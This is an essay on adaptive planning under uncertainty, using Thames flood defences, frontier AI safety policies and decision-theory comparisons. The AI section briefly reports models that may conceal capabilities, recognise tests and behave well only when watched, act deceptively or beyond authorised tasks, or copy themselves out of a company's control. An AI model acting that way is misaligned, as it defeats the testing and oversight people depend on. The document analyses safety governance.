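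The agency finds that the four cheaper options have very similar costs and benefits. It cannot justify the second gates and locks on current projections, but it expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses. By then, raising the upstream walls again would change the riverside too much, so the gates would have to keep out many ordinary high tides as well. Much later, the agency might have to convert the barrier into a barrage, which would stay permanently closed.

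### Working back from 2070

The date by which the agency must decide is the date of the threshold, less the time needed for construction and planning. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years to plan, design and build the new or upgraded barrier. With a threshold in 2070, the agency therefore had to decide by 2050. In 2023 it allowed ten more years so that planning and approval could finish before construction began:

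2070 − 20 years of construction − 10 years of planning = 2040.

The decision date moved by a decade, although the threshold had not changed. The agency made a similar correction for the downstream walls. It had allowed five years to plan the work due by 2040 and now allows 10 to 15, so planning has to begin by 2030 at the latest, and earlier once the agency adds the time for building.

### The general method

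Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and colleagues (2013) set out the general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. Planners first agree on their objectives. For each possible action, they then identify the conditions under which it would no longer meet those objectives. These conditions are called the action's adaptation tipping point. The term refers to the failure of a policy, not to a sudden shift in the climate.

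A tipping point is a condition, such as 60 cm of sea-level rise, and planners use scenarios to estimate when it might occur. The table uses invented numbers for a small coastal town.

| Action | Works until the sea has risen by | Tipping point at 5 mm a year | Tipping point at 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present walls | 20 cm | Year 40 | Year 13 |
| Higher walls | 60 cm | Year 120 | Year 40 |
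| Tidal barrier | 150 cm | Year 300 | Year 100 |

Next, the planners draw a pathways map, which looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, with junctions where the town can change to another line. One route goes from the present walls to higher walls and then to a barrier, and another goes straight to the barrier. The planners compare the routes by cost, side effects and the choices each leaves open. They then decide what to do now and what to prepare for later.

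Finally, they choose signposts to watch and set the triggers. A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work:

trigger level = tipping point − (yearly rise × years needed).

Suppose the barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and has to be ready when the sea has risen 60 cm, the limit of the higher walls. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm during the work, so the town should start when the rise reaches 45 cm. At 15 mm a year, it will rise 45 cm during the work, so the town should start at 15 cm.

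Choosing the wrong trigger is expensive. If the town waits until the sea has risen 45 cm and the rise is fast, the barrier will be ready 20 years after the walls stop being enough. If it acts at 15 cm and the rise is slow, it will start building 60 years too soon. The town therefore has to track how fast the sea is rising as well as its level.

The main government use of the method is the Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and freshwater supply. The programme has its own commissioner and fund, both established by law, and the government reassesses its strategies every six years. Some of its measures are easy to adjust. For example, the Dutch add sand to their coast to protect it, and they can add more if the sea rises faster.

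### What the Thames reviews found

The agency reviews the Thames plan every five years and updates it every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. It watches ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- the operation of the barrier
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and deposition
- habitat
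- the estuary's value to society, culture and business
- what the public and organisations think about flood risk

The ten-year review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose about 15 cm between 1911 and 2018. It rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year over the whole period, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 onwards. The review also found that 97.5% of the tidal defences met or exceeded their target condition, and that the area's population had grown by 14% since 2009.

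In the 2023 update, the agency concluded that it was on the right pathway but had to take some steps sooner. It moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. In a press release, it attributed the earlier milestones to accelerating sea-level rise. This explanation is incomplete, because *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) states that the sea was rising at the rates the original plan had anticipated, and therefore leaves the barrier's date at 2070.

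A better model of closures also contributed to the change. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations that combine sea-level rise with storm surges, river flows, forecasting errors and multi-year tidal cycles. When these cycles peak, the barrier has to close more often, so it could exceed its limit of 50 closures sooner than sea-level rise alone would suggest.

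The update also reopened the choice among options. The original plan had favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so the agency kept them all and will reassess them by 2030.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of the report, the officials said the Environment Agency was using the gates more than it had expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it took the full 30 years, the decision to build would be due between 2020 and 2030, so the agency may already be late. The agency responded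 that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

### The value of waiting

Adaptive pathways can save money because planners who wait may learn more before they have to spend. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose a city must choose between building a barrier now, for £10 billion, and waiting 20 years. There is a 50% chance that the sea will rise quickly, in which case a city without a barrier will suffer £30 billion of irreversible damage. Waiting costs £1 billion in extra maintenance, and a barrier built later costs £12 billion because the work is rushed. The example ignores discounting.

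| Strategy | Cost if the rise is slow | Cost if the rise is fast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £10 billion | £10 billion | £10 billion |
| Wait, and learn in time to build | £1 billion | £13 billion | £7 billion |
| Wait, and learn too late | £1 billion | £31 billion | £16 billion |

If the city is sure to learn in time, waiting lowers the expected cost by £3 billion, which is the option value. If it will learn only after the damage, building the barrier at once is better. When the chance of learning in time is p, the expected cost of waiting is £(16 − 9p) billion, which is less than the £10 billion expected cost of building at once only if p is more than two-thirds.

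People can also agree to wait even if they disagree about how fast the sea will rise. If the city is sure to learn in time whether the rise will be fast, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a fast rise is below 75%. The disagreement matters again if they doubt that the warning will come early enough.

Keeping options open also usually takes resources. Until the Environment Agency chooses a site on the Thames, it needs rights to land for every option, including the marshes for flood storage. It has marked out 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend Reach as areas of interest. It has to secure the land it needs by 2050. Demand for land in the estuary is very high, so without this protection other development could remove an option before the agency decides whether to use it.

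### Finding a trend in noisy data

Natural variation can hide a signal or imitate one. In the winter of 2013/14, the agency closed the barrier more than 50 times, over twice as often as in any earlier winter, as Carbon Brief reported. But rain caused most of the closures. Of the 43 closures that year up to 18 February, 38 were to reduce river flooding and five were because of the tide, according to another Carbon Brief article.

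The barrier had closed 173 times by the end of that winter. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, puts the total at just over 221 by August 2026, or about four closures a year since that winter. A planner who had treated one year with more than 50 closures as the trigger for replacing the barrier would have started because of a wet winter.

The agency avoids this mistake by setting its limit as an average, but an average responds slowly. If closures grew steadily by three a year, a ten-year average would be about 14 below the current figure. The agency had the same difficulty with river flows in its ten-year review, because they seemed to be increasing but varied too much for it to tell whether the change would last.

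Brand and Haigh's simulations partly solve the problem because the agency can act on projected closures before the actual number rises, but the trigger then depends on a forecast. The officials cited by the Financial Times expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, more than ten times the recent average. Such a steep rise is possible because a few extra centimetres of sea level can bring many ordinary high tides over the threshold at once. A rise that sudden would make the number of closures a poor early warning, so sea level would be a better signpost.

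### Acting in time

If closures reach 50 a year by 2035 and the upstream walls are not ready until 2050, the barrier could operate above its limit for 15 years. To gain time, the agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, and better forecasts would let it avoid unnecessary closures. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes Ivan Haigh, who helped develop the simulations, as fairly confident that these two measures, together with higher walls in London, could keep the barrier in use until 2050 or 2060, which is still short of the official date of 2070. Parts of west London would also face more river flooding, and the agency has promised to work on other protection for them.

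The hydrologist Hannah Cloke argues in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* for a decision before 2040, since the present barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood. Construction began in 1974, so deciding what to build and where took about two-thirds of that time. This supports the agency's choice to allow more time for planning, but also suggests that ten years may not be enough.

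Regular reviews reduce the danger of missing a trigger, but a plan that the agency updates only every ten years can fall behind if a threshold arrives 10 or 20 years early. The method allows the agency to decide sooner, and the reassessment due by 2030 would be an obvious time to do so.

### Choices that close off others

Early steps can remove later options even when a plan still lists them. People keep moving into the area behind the defences, which makes it harder to give up any of that land to the river. Walls and embankments also stop mudflats and saltmarsh from moving inland as the sea rises. The agency now expects the estuary to lose 598 hectares of this habitat by 2105.

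A planner can limit the problem by checking each step against the ones that might follow. The agency has done this for the barrier, since it could add second gates and locks at any of the three sites. But some choices would still make later changes harder. An upgrade at Woolwich would need further improvements before the agency could convert it, and a new barrier would commit London to one site for a century or more.

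### Keeping to the plan

A trigger is useful only if somebody pays for the action attached to it. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012. Inflation and faster deterioration of the defences each explain part of the increase. The engineering institution IET has reported a funding gap. The latest estimate for a new barrier alone is at least £20 billion, more than double the earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. Rosanes notes that the government has not decided how to pay for it.

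The agency also depends on the private landowners and other bodies that maintain most of the walls upstream of the barrier. Rosanes reports doubts within the agency about whether it can get enough of them to cooperate. If they miss the 2050 deadline, the barrier will have to close more often, which could mean replacing it sooner.

The Dutch arrangement partly addresses this criticism. A fund set up by law and a commissioner make it harder for a government to postpone flood defence whenever money is short, although a later parliament could change the law. The British plan has clear deadlines but no comparable fund to support them.

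### Abrupt change

Adaptive pathways work best when conditions change slowly compared with the time needed to respond. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise by about 11 cm during 30 years of planning and construction. A rise of 15 metres by 2300 would mean an average of 5.5 cm a year, or more than 1.6 metres in the same 30 years. That is more than the total rise by 2100 in the official higher scenario. At that rate, London would have to start building long before the sea came near the limit of its defences.

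Planners can respond by monitoring the Antarctic ice sheet as well as sea level at Southend, since the ice measurements might reveal an acceleration earlier. But an earlier signal is usually less certain, so a government that acts on it must accept more false alarms. Planners could also make new defences easier to enlarge, or start some work before any trigger is reached. The planned defences are still too low for the worst case, because the agency designed its pathways for a little over 4 metres.

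The signposts also give no warning of a single extreme storm. If the chance of a storm tide too high for the barrier stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one by 2070 would be about 4%, even if the agency met every deadline. Only higher defences or better preparation for a flood would reduce that risk, and the city would have to pay for them before any sign that it needed them.

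## Frontier AI: safety policies and government plans built on triggers

AI companies already make some decisions in stages. The leading laboratories have published frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Researchers have proposed similar plans for governments. Like the plan for the Thames, these documents set out in advance how people should respond to evidence. To work as a staged plan, a framework needs a measurable signpost, a trigger, an action prepared in advance, enough lead time, and someone who has to act.

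### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI tests for "High" and "Critical" capabilities, and Google DeepMind watches for Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that all three companies have clear internal triggers. Each company promises to halt or withhold deployment of a model that reaches a threshold without the required safeguards. The frameworks also name the people who decide and the documents they need to see.

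Mengesha based this account on Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 policy. Anthropic has since revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The company describes the policy as voluntary. It also publishes risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm, and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates.

One of these goals is an example of preparing an action in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Its own method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and finding weaknesses is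 easier than removing them. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

### Measuring the danger

AI capabilities are harder to measure than sea level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026, notes that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. A benchmark can no longer serve as a signpost once models reach its ceiling. The report describes the best models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of novel reasoning. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

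Tests can also miss a capability or bad tendency that a model already has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limits of the company's assessment: its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

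Companies can respond by setting triggers low, using several safeguards at once and letting outsiders check the tests. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Outside checks should catch careless testing and biased reporting, but outsiders may be no better than the company at finding a capability that a model conceals.

### How early a trigger has to be

The trigger formula for sea defences assumes a steady yearly rise. AI capabilities may instead double at regular intervals, so the calculation becomes

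trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time).

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a human expert 160 hours, and that a laboratory needs eight months to prepare its safeguards. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double twice in those eight months, so the laboratory should start preparing when AI reaches 40 hours. If it doubles every two months, the laboratory should start at 10 hours. A laboratory that waited until 40 hours because it expected the slower pace would have only four months to prepare if the faster pace occurred.

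A government could also create lead time by slowing development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*; Amodei, 2026). His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule that capabilities may not pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety. Under the speed limit, a company would at first wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

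In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland estimates how much time these waits would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a pause.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

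The figures are medians from wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI systems begin improving themselves, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks.

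Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead while giving society very little extra time.

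### Who has to act

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision shows that a company can act on a bad test result, and giving up a planned launch is better evidence of commitment than a published promise. But OpenAI set the standards and made the decision itself, so this does not show what it would do if the delay threatened its survival, or if the tests had missed the problem.

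Anthropic's release pause is also voluntary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety measures to keep up with development. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

In December 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that. These deadlines implement an accord that the companies signed voluntarily in September. They could help build the oversight that a staged plan needs, but they tie action to dates rather than to what AI systems can do.

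State laws are binding but narrower. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and they must report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Published frameworks and audits let outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but requiring a framework does not ensure that its triggers are strict.

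Amodei would go further and let the government block both the release and the internal training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This would make someone who does not profit from the model responsible for acting. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low.

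### When prevention fails

Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks for covering how to prevent a disaster but not what to do if prevention fails. Each company's triggers deal with one type of hazard at a time. The frameworks have no plan for a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology laboratories, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot yet improve itself. The companies and agencies involved might first learn of each other's plans during a crisis.

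Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of responses. An authority would describe scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps between the plans, and the participants would practise their plans in drills. A company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger.

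In support, Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay. The registry would solve only part of this problem, because companies would learn from it how others intend to respond, but not how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous.

Mengesha accepts that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that industry might influence the choice of scenarios. Companies also have a reason to keep their triggers vague, because a precise one limits what they can do when a rival gets ahead. Bonds could counter this, provided an independent party decides whether a company has reached its trigger.

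### Triggers for governments

RAND's report on forecasting suggests that governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger would be hard to apply today. The report calls on laboratories to develop a standard way to measure automation, and warns that they may not want to share the results.

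The report also sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives.

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, international forums | Now | Useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 |
| Support for research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is costly |
| Security and safety measures | When a system shows a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
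| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | The effects are measurable, but benefit systems take years to set up |
| Aggressive near-term safety rules | If transformative AI is likely soon | They make sense only on a short timeline |

The first row reflects a common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, they will merely have acquired useful skills early. The report also includes counterarguments. Premature rules can favour large companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries they prevent. The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending, since one can always point to a possible catastrophe.

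RAND recommends looking for actions that are valuable in many futures, which is close to robust satisficing. This works well for expertise and testing because they cost little compared with the possible harm. It helps less in deciding whether to slow AI development, which would be very valuable in some futures and very harmful in others.

The authors warn against letting signposts trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and many supposedly difficult benchmarks without much change in policy, and people disagree about what such milestones mean. The authors therefore treat signposts as a reason to reassess a policy. By contrast, Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that, for public bodies, stricter controls or a suspension should begin automatically if certain capabilities or patterns of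 misuse appear. Xavier acknowledges that the proposal is untested.

Automatic triggers make the most sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending a system in one government department. For national policy, RAND's caution is reasonable, but the history it cites can also support automatic triggers. If governments did little after earlier milestones, they may also do little after the next one unless they have committed in advance to act.

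None of these works is a full RDM, info-gap or adaptive pathways study of AI strategy. Mengesha recommends RDM but does not simulate futures or compare strategies, and cites an RDM study of British support for nuclear power but none of AI. An RDM study of AI strategy would need a model that links each strategy to its results, as the Bureau of Reclamation's model does for the Colorado River. Lifland's model estimates how long a policy would delay certain capabilities, but a full study would also have to estimate how much harm the delay would prevent.

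### The economic case for gradual adoption

Economists have made a more formal case for proceeding by stages. In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, the damage in each sector that uses it will exceed what it produces there, and some sectors will be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should adopt the technology when

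extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck.

The table applies their formula to invented inputs. At first there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case the chance of a disaster is roughly 10% a year. Half the sectors that use the technology could not switch back. The technology starts out 1.5 times as productive as the old one, which grows at 2% a year, and the discount rate is 5%.

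| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Largest acceptable damage, as a multiple of output, if the technology grows 3% a year | If it grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No adoption | No adoption |
| 10 | 27% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 5% | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Adoption starts in the least dangerous sectors and then speeds up. A technology that grows faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with its power. Companies adopt it too quickly if they do not bear all of the damage. A government can help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

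These results depend on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about harms from real use, faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner, particularly if people can reverse the adoption. Waiting also reveals little about rare disasters, as with the extinction risk in Jones's model. If a harmful technology caused a disaster at a rate of 1% a year, ten years without one would lower the 50% in the table to 48%.

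In the model, damage also occurs only in sectors that have adopted the technology. This assumption fits one of the paper's examples, in which schools cannot stop using chatbots after finding that they harm learning. It fits a superintelligence less well, because a single laboratory could put people in every sector at risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. In their model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator, and that gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping the scale of the technology and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Because the company is always at least as keen to expand as society would be with the same information, any choice it makes to stay below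 the cap benefits society too.

This applies maximin to what the company knows and wants. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the concerned and sceptical forecasters could agree to have a speed limit but disagree about where to set it.

### Rivals and rewritten rules

A country that follows a staged plan may fall behind one that does not. RAND compares the race between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side may speed up for fear of the other even though both might be better off cooperating. Companies have the same problem. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed letting developers lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the threshold without it. This protects careful companies from losing their position, but one reckless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards.

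Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. Bostrom's brief pause would face the same difficulty. The American lead may be long enough for six months of safety work, but not for ten years of it.

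Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers countries a selfish reason for caution. If AI accidents become common, a country that adopts advanced AI later but manages it better could gain more in the long run than the country that had it first. This is plausible in the futures Jackson considers, which lie between abundance and catastrophe. The argument would not persuade a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate permanently.

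Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Three versions of Anthropic's policy took effect within ten weeks in 2026, and the company's August risk report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A plan that responds to evidence has to change, and the Environment Agency has also revised its dates for the Thames. But an AI company has a commercial reason to loosen its rules. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each revision so outsiders can see the changes, but they cannot stop one they consider dangerous unless a law or contract gives them that power.

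### Dangers that come without warning

Capability tests would give no warning of a system that became dangerous suddenly, or that hid its abilities until nobody could switch it off. Some preparations can be made without waiting for a warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and build defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict its pace. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when a country that could ride out a nuclear strike had less reason to fire first. It could reduce the risk of war however fast AI advances, but it offers less protection against a country losing control of its own AI systems.

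To guard against that danger, a limit has to apply before any test fails. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules based on capability thresholds, and thinks disputes over individual models are unavoidable with present methods of assessing risk. A cap would avoid some of those disputes, but it would delay medical and economic benefits if the danger turned out not to be real.

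## How the methods compare with each other and with expected utility

Researchers have applied several of these methods to the same problems in climate policy, water supply and flood defence to see whether the choice of method changes the recommendation. Philosophers have also asked whether robust satisficing is a real alternative to expected utility or just a rough way of calculating it.

### RDM and adaptive pathways on one river

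Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, applied both methods to the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river that resembles part of the Rhine delta. All three had helped develop adaptive pathways. They used the same computer model and the same 20 options for both methods, including higher dikes, side channels and floating houses. The climate, land use and strength of the dikes were uncertain. They measured deaths, flood damage and construction costs over 100 years.

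For robust decision making (RDM), the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures without any new defences. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and 91% of those 972 combined severe climate change with urban growth. The researchers then combined and revised options by hand, testing 14 policies in 70,000 simulations. In the resulting plan, the authorities first build dikes to withstand a 1-in-500-year flood, then strengthen them for a 1-in-1,000-year flood if days with very low river flow become more frequent, which is an early sign of severe climate change.

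For adaptive pathways, a search algorithm tested 1,000 sequences of actions, each in 200 futures. It scored them on six measures, the average and the spread of deaths, damage and costs, with lower being better on each. It kept 11 pathways, each of which could improve on one measure only by getting worse on another.

The two analyses shared only one solution, raising the dikes for a 1-in-1,000-year flood. This was partly because they used different triggers. The algorithm's pathways moved to the next action only after a flood or other damaging event, whereas the RDM plan responded to an early warning. But the plans were similar in quality. When the researchers scored the RDM plan on the algorithm's six measures, none of the 11 pathways was better overall.

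Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched for plans, rather than from the methods themselves. Adaptive pathways do not require a search algorithm, and RDM analysts can use one too. RDM also left many choices to the researchers. After the first round, for example, they lowered the threshold for failure from €50 billion in damage to €10 billion. Starting with the lower figure would have produced too many failures to explain clearly. Another team might have chosen differently and reached a different plan.

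Kwakkel and colleagues recommend combining adaptive pathways with RDM. Tipping points in adaptive pathways are usually limits on one variable, whereas RDM can find limits that involve several at once. Planners can then use RDM's limits to decide when to switch from one action to the next.

### RDM, info-gap and least-cost planning

In 2012, Hall, Lempert and colleagues used RDM and info-gap to compare policies on greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might cross an unknown threshold. A draft of their study, which Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, tested four strategies in 2,662 futures with a modified version of Nordhaus's DICE model. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities.

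Sniedovich objected that the researchers could easily have checked each strategy in all 2,662 futures, instead of using info-gap to search outwards from an estimate. He also disputed the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, because Ben-Haim tells users of info-gap to choose the most robust one. If the draft is right, the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly reflects the researchers' own judgement of the trade-offs.

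Matrosov and colleagues made two similar comparisons for London's water supply in 2013. According to Kwakkel and colleagues, RDM's results were again fairly similar to info-gap's, but quite different from those of economic optimisation. The optimisation searched all plausible combinations of schemes for the cheapest schedule. The RDM analysis covered fewer options but tested them against more kinds of uncertainty and on more measures of performance. Each analysis included things the other left out, and Matrosov and colleagues recommended using both.

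*Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) combines expected value with robustness, again for London. It measures risk as the expected yearly cost of restrictions on water use. A plan is robust if it keeps this risk tolerable over a wide range of future conditions. Planners can then see how much more they would have to invest for each increase in robustness. They use expected value within each possible climate but do not need to agree on how likely each climate is.

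In these studies, the methods gave similar results when they were applied to a short list of options, and differed more when one method used a computer search to find options. Roach and colleagues' comparison of info-gap with an optimisation method also found substantial differences, which fits this pattern. There are too few studies to be sure, but the list of options may matter more than the rule for choosing among them.

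### When a robust choice is worth its cost

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust strategies with expected utility and the precautionary principle. In its model, a community gains from activities that pollute a lake, but pollution above some unknown level could cause eutrophication, in which algae take over, perhaps permanently.

Lempert and Collins tried three versions of robustness: giving up some expected performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing well enough over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. Similar strategies were the most robust under all three. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

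The table uses invented numbers to show why the set of options matters. A town chooses how much waste to discharge into a lake that may be fragile. Experts put the chance that the lake is fragile at anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the town's best guess is 20%. The figures are net benefits in millions of pounds.

| Discharge | If the lake is tolerant | If it is fragile | Expected value at a 10% chance that it is fragile | At 20% | At 50% |
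|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | −50 | 85 | 70 | 25 |
| Moderate | 70 | 40 | 67 | 64 | 55 |
| Light | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Heavy discharge has the highest expected value at the best guess. Moderate discharge is worth only £6 million less at the best guess and £30 million more if the most pessimistic expert is right, so it is an attractive compromise. If light discharge were the only alternative to heavy discharge, the town would have to give up £25 million at the best guess to gain £20 million at the pessimistic estimate.

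A very cautious town might use maximin and choose light discharge, because its worst result is £45 million, compared with £40 million for moderate discharge. But at the best guess, light discharge yields £19 million less than moderate discharge. Lempert and Collins argue that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings.

A town that maximises expected value could also choose moderate discharge if it thought the lake had a more than 25% chance of being fragile. That choice alone therefore does not show whether the town has rejected expected value or is just more pessimistic about the lake.

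### Hidden probabilities

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine in *Tough enough?* whether robust satisficing, as RDM researchers recommend it, is a sound rule for decisions under deep uncertainty. The first of their two challenges is that the rule may rely on the kind of probabilities it is supposed to avoid.

If every simulated future is equally likely, and success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, then a strategy's expected utility equals the share of futures in which it succeeds. This makes the objection about counting futures in the Colorado study more exact. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out in 1972 that their own measure of robustness was similarly equivalent to expected utility.

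Analysts can instead count the probability distributions under which a strategy meets a target. Suppose the town needs an expected benefit of at least £50 million. Moderate discharge provides this for every probability between 10% and 50% that the lake is fragile. Heavy discharge provides it only up to 33%, which covers about 58% of the range. But the 58% figure weights every part of the range equally, and averaging the range with those weights gives a single probability of 30%. If the town accepts the weights, it could just calculate expected value at 30%. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar point against assigning probabilities to probabilities.

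Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible defence. Weights on a set of possibilities are probabilities only if exactly one of those possibilities is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is incomplete, the right opinion is imprecise. On this view, the right opinion about the lake would be the whole range from 10% to 50%, and no single number in it would be correct. The weights would therefore measure how much of the range supports an option, not how likely each number is to be correct.

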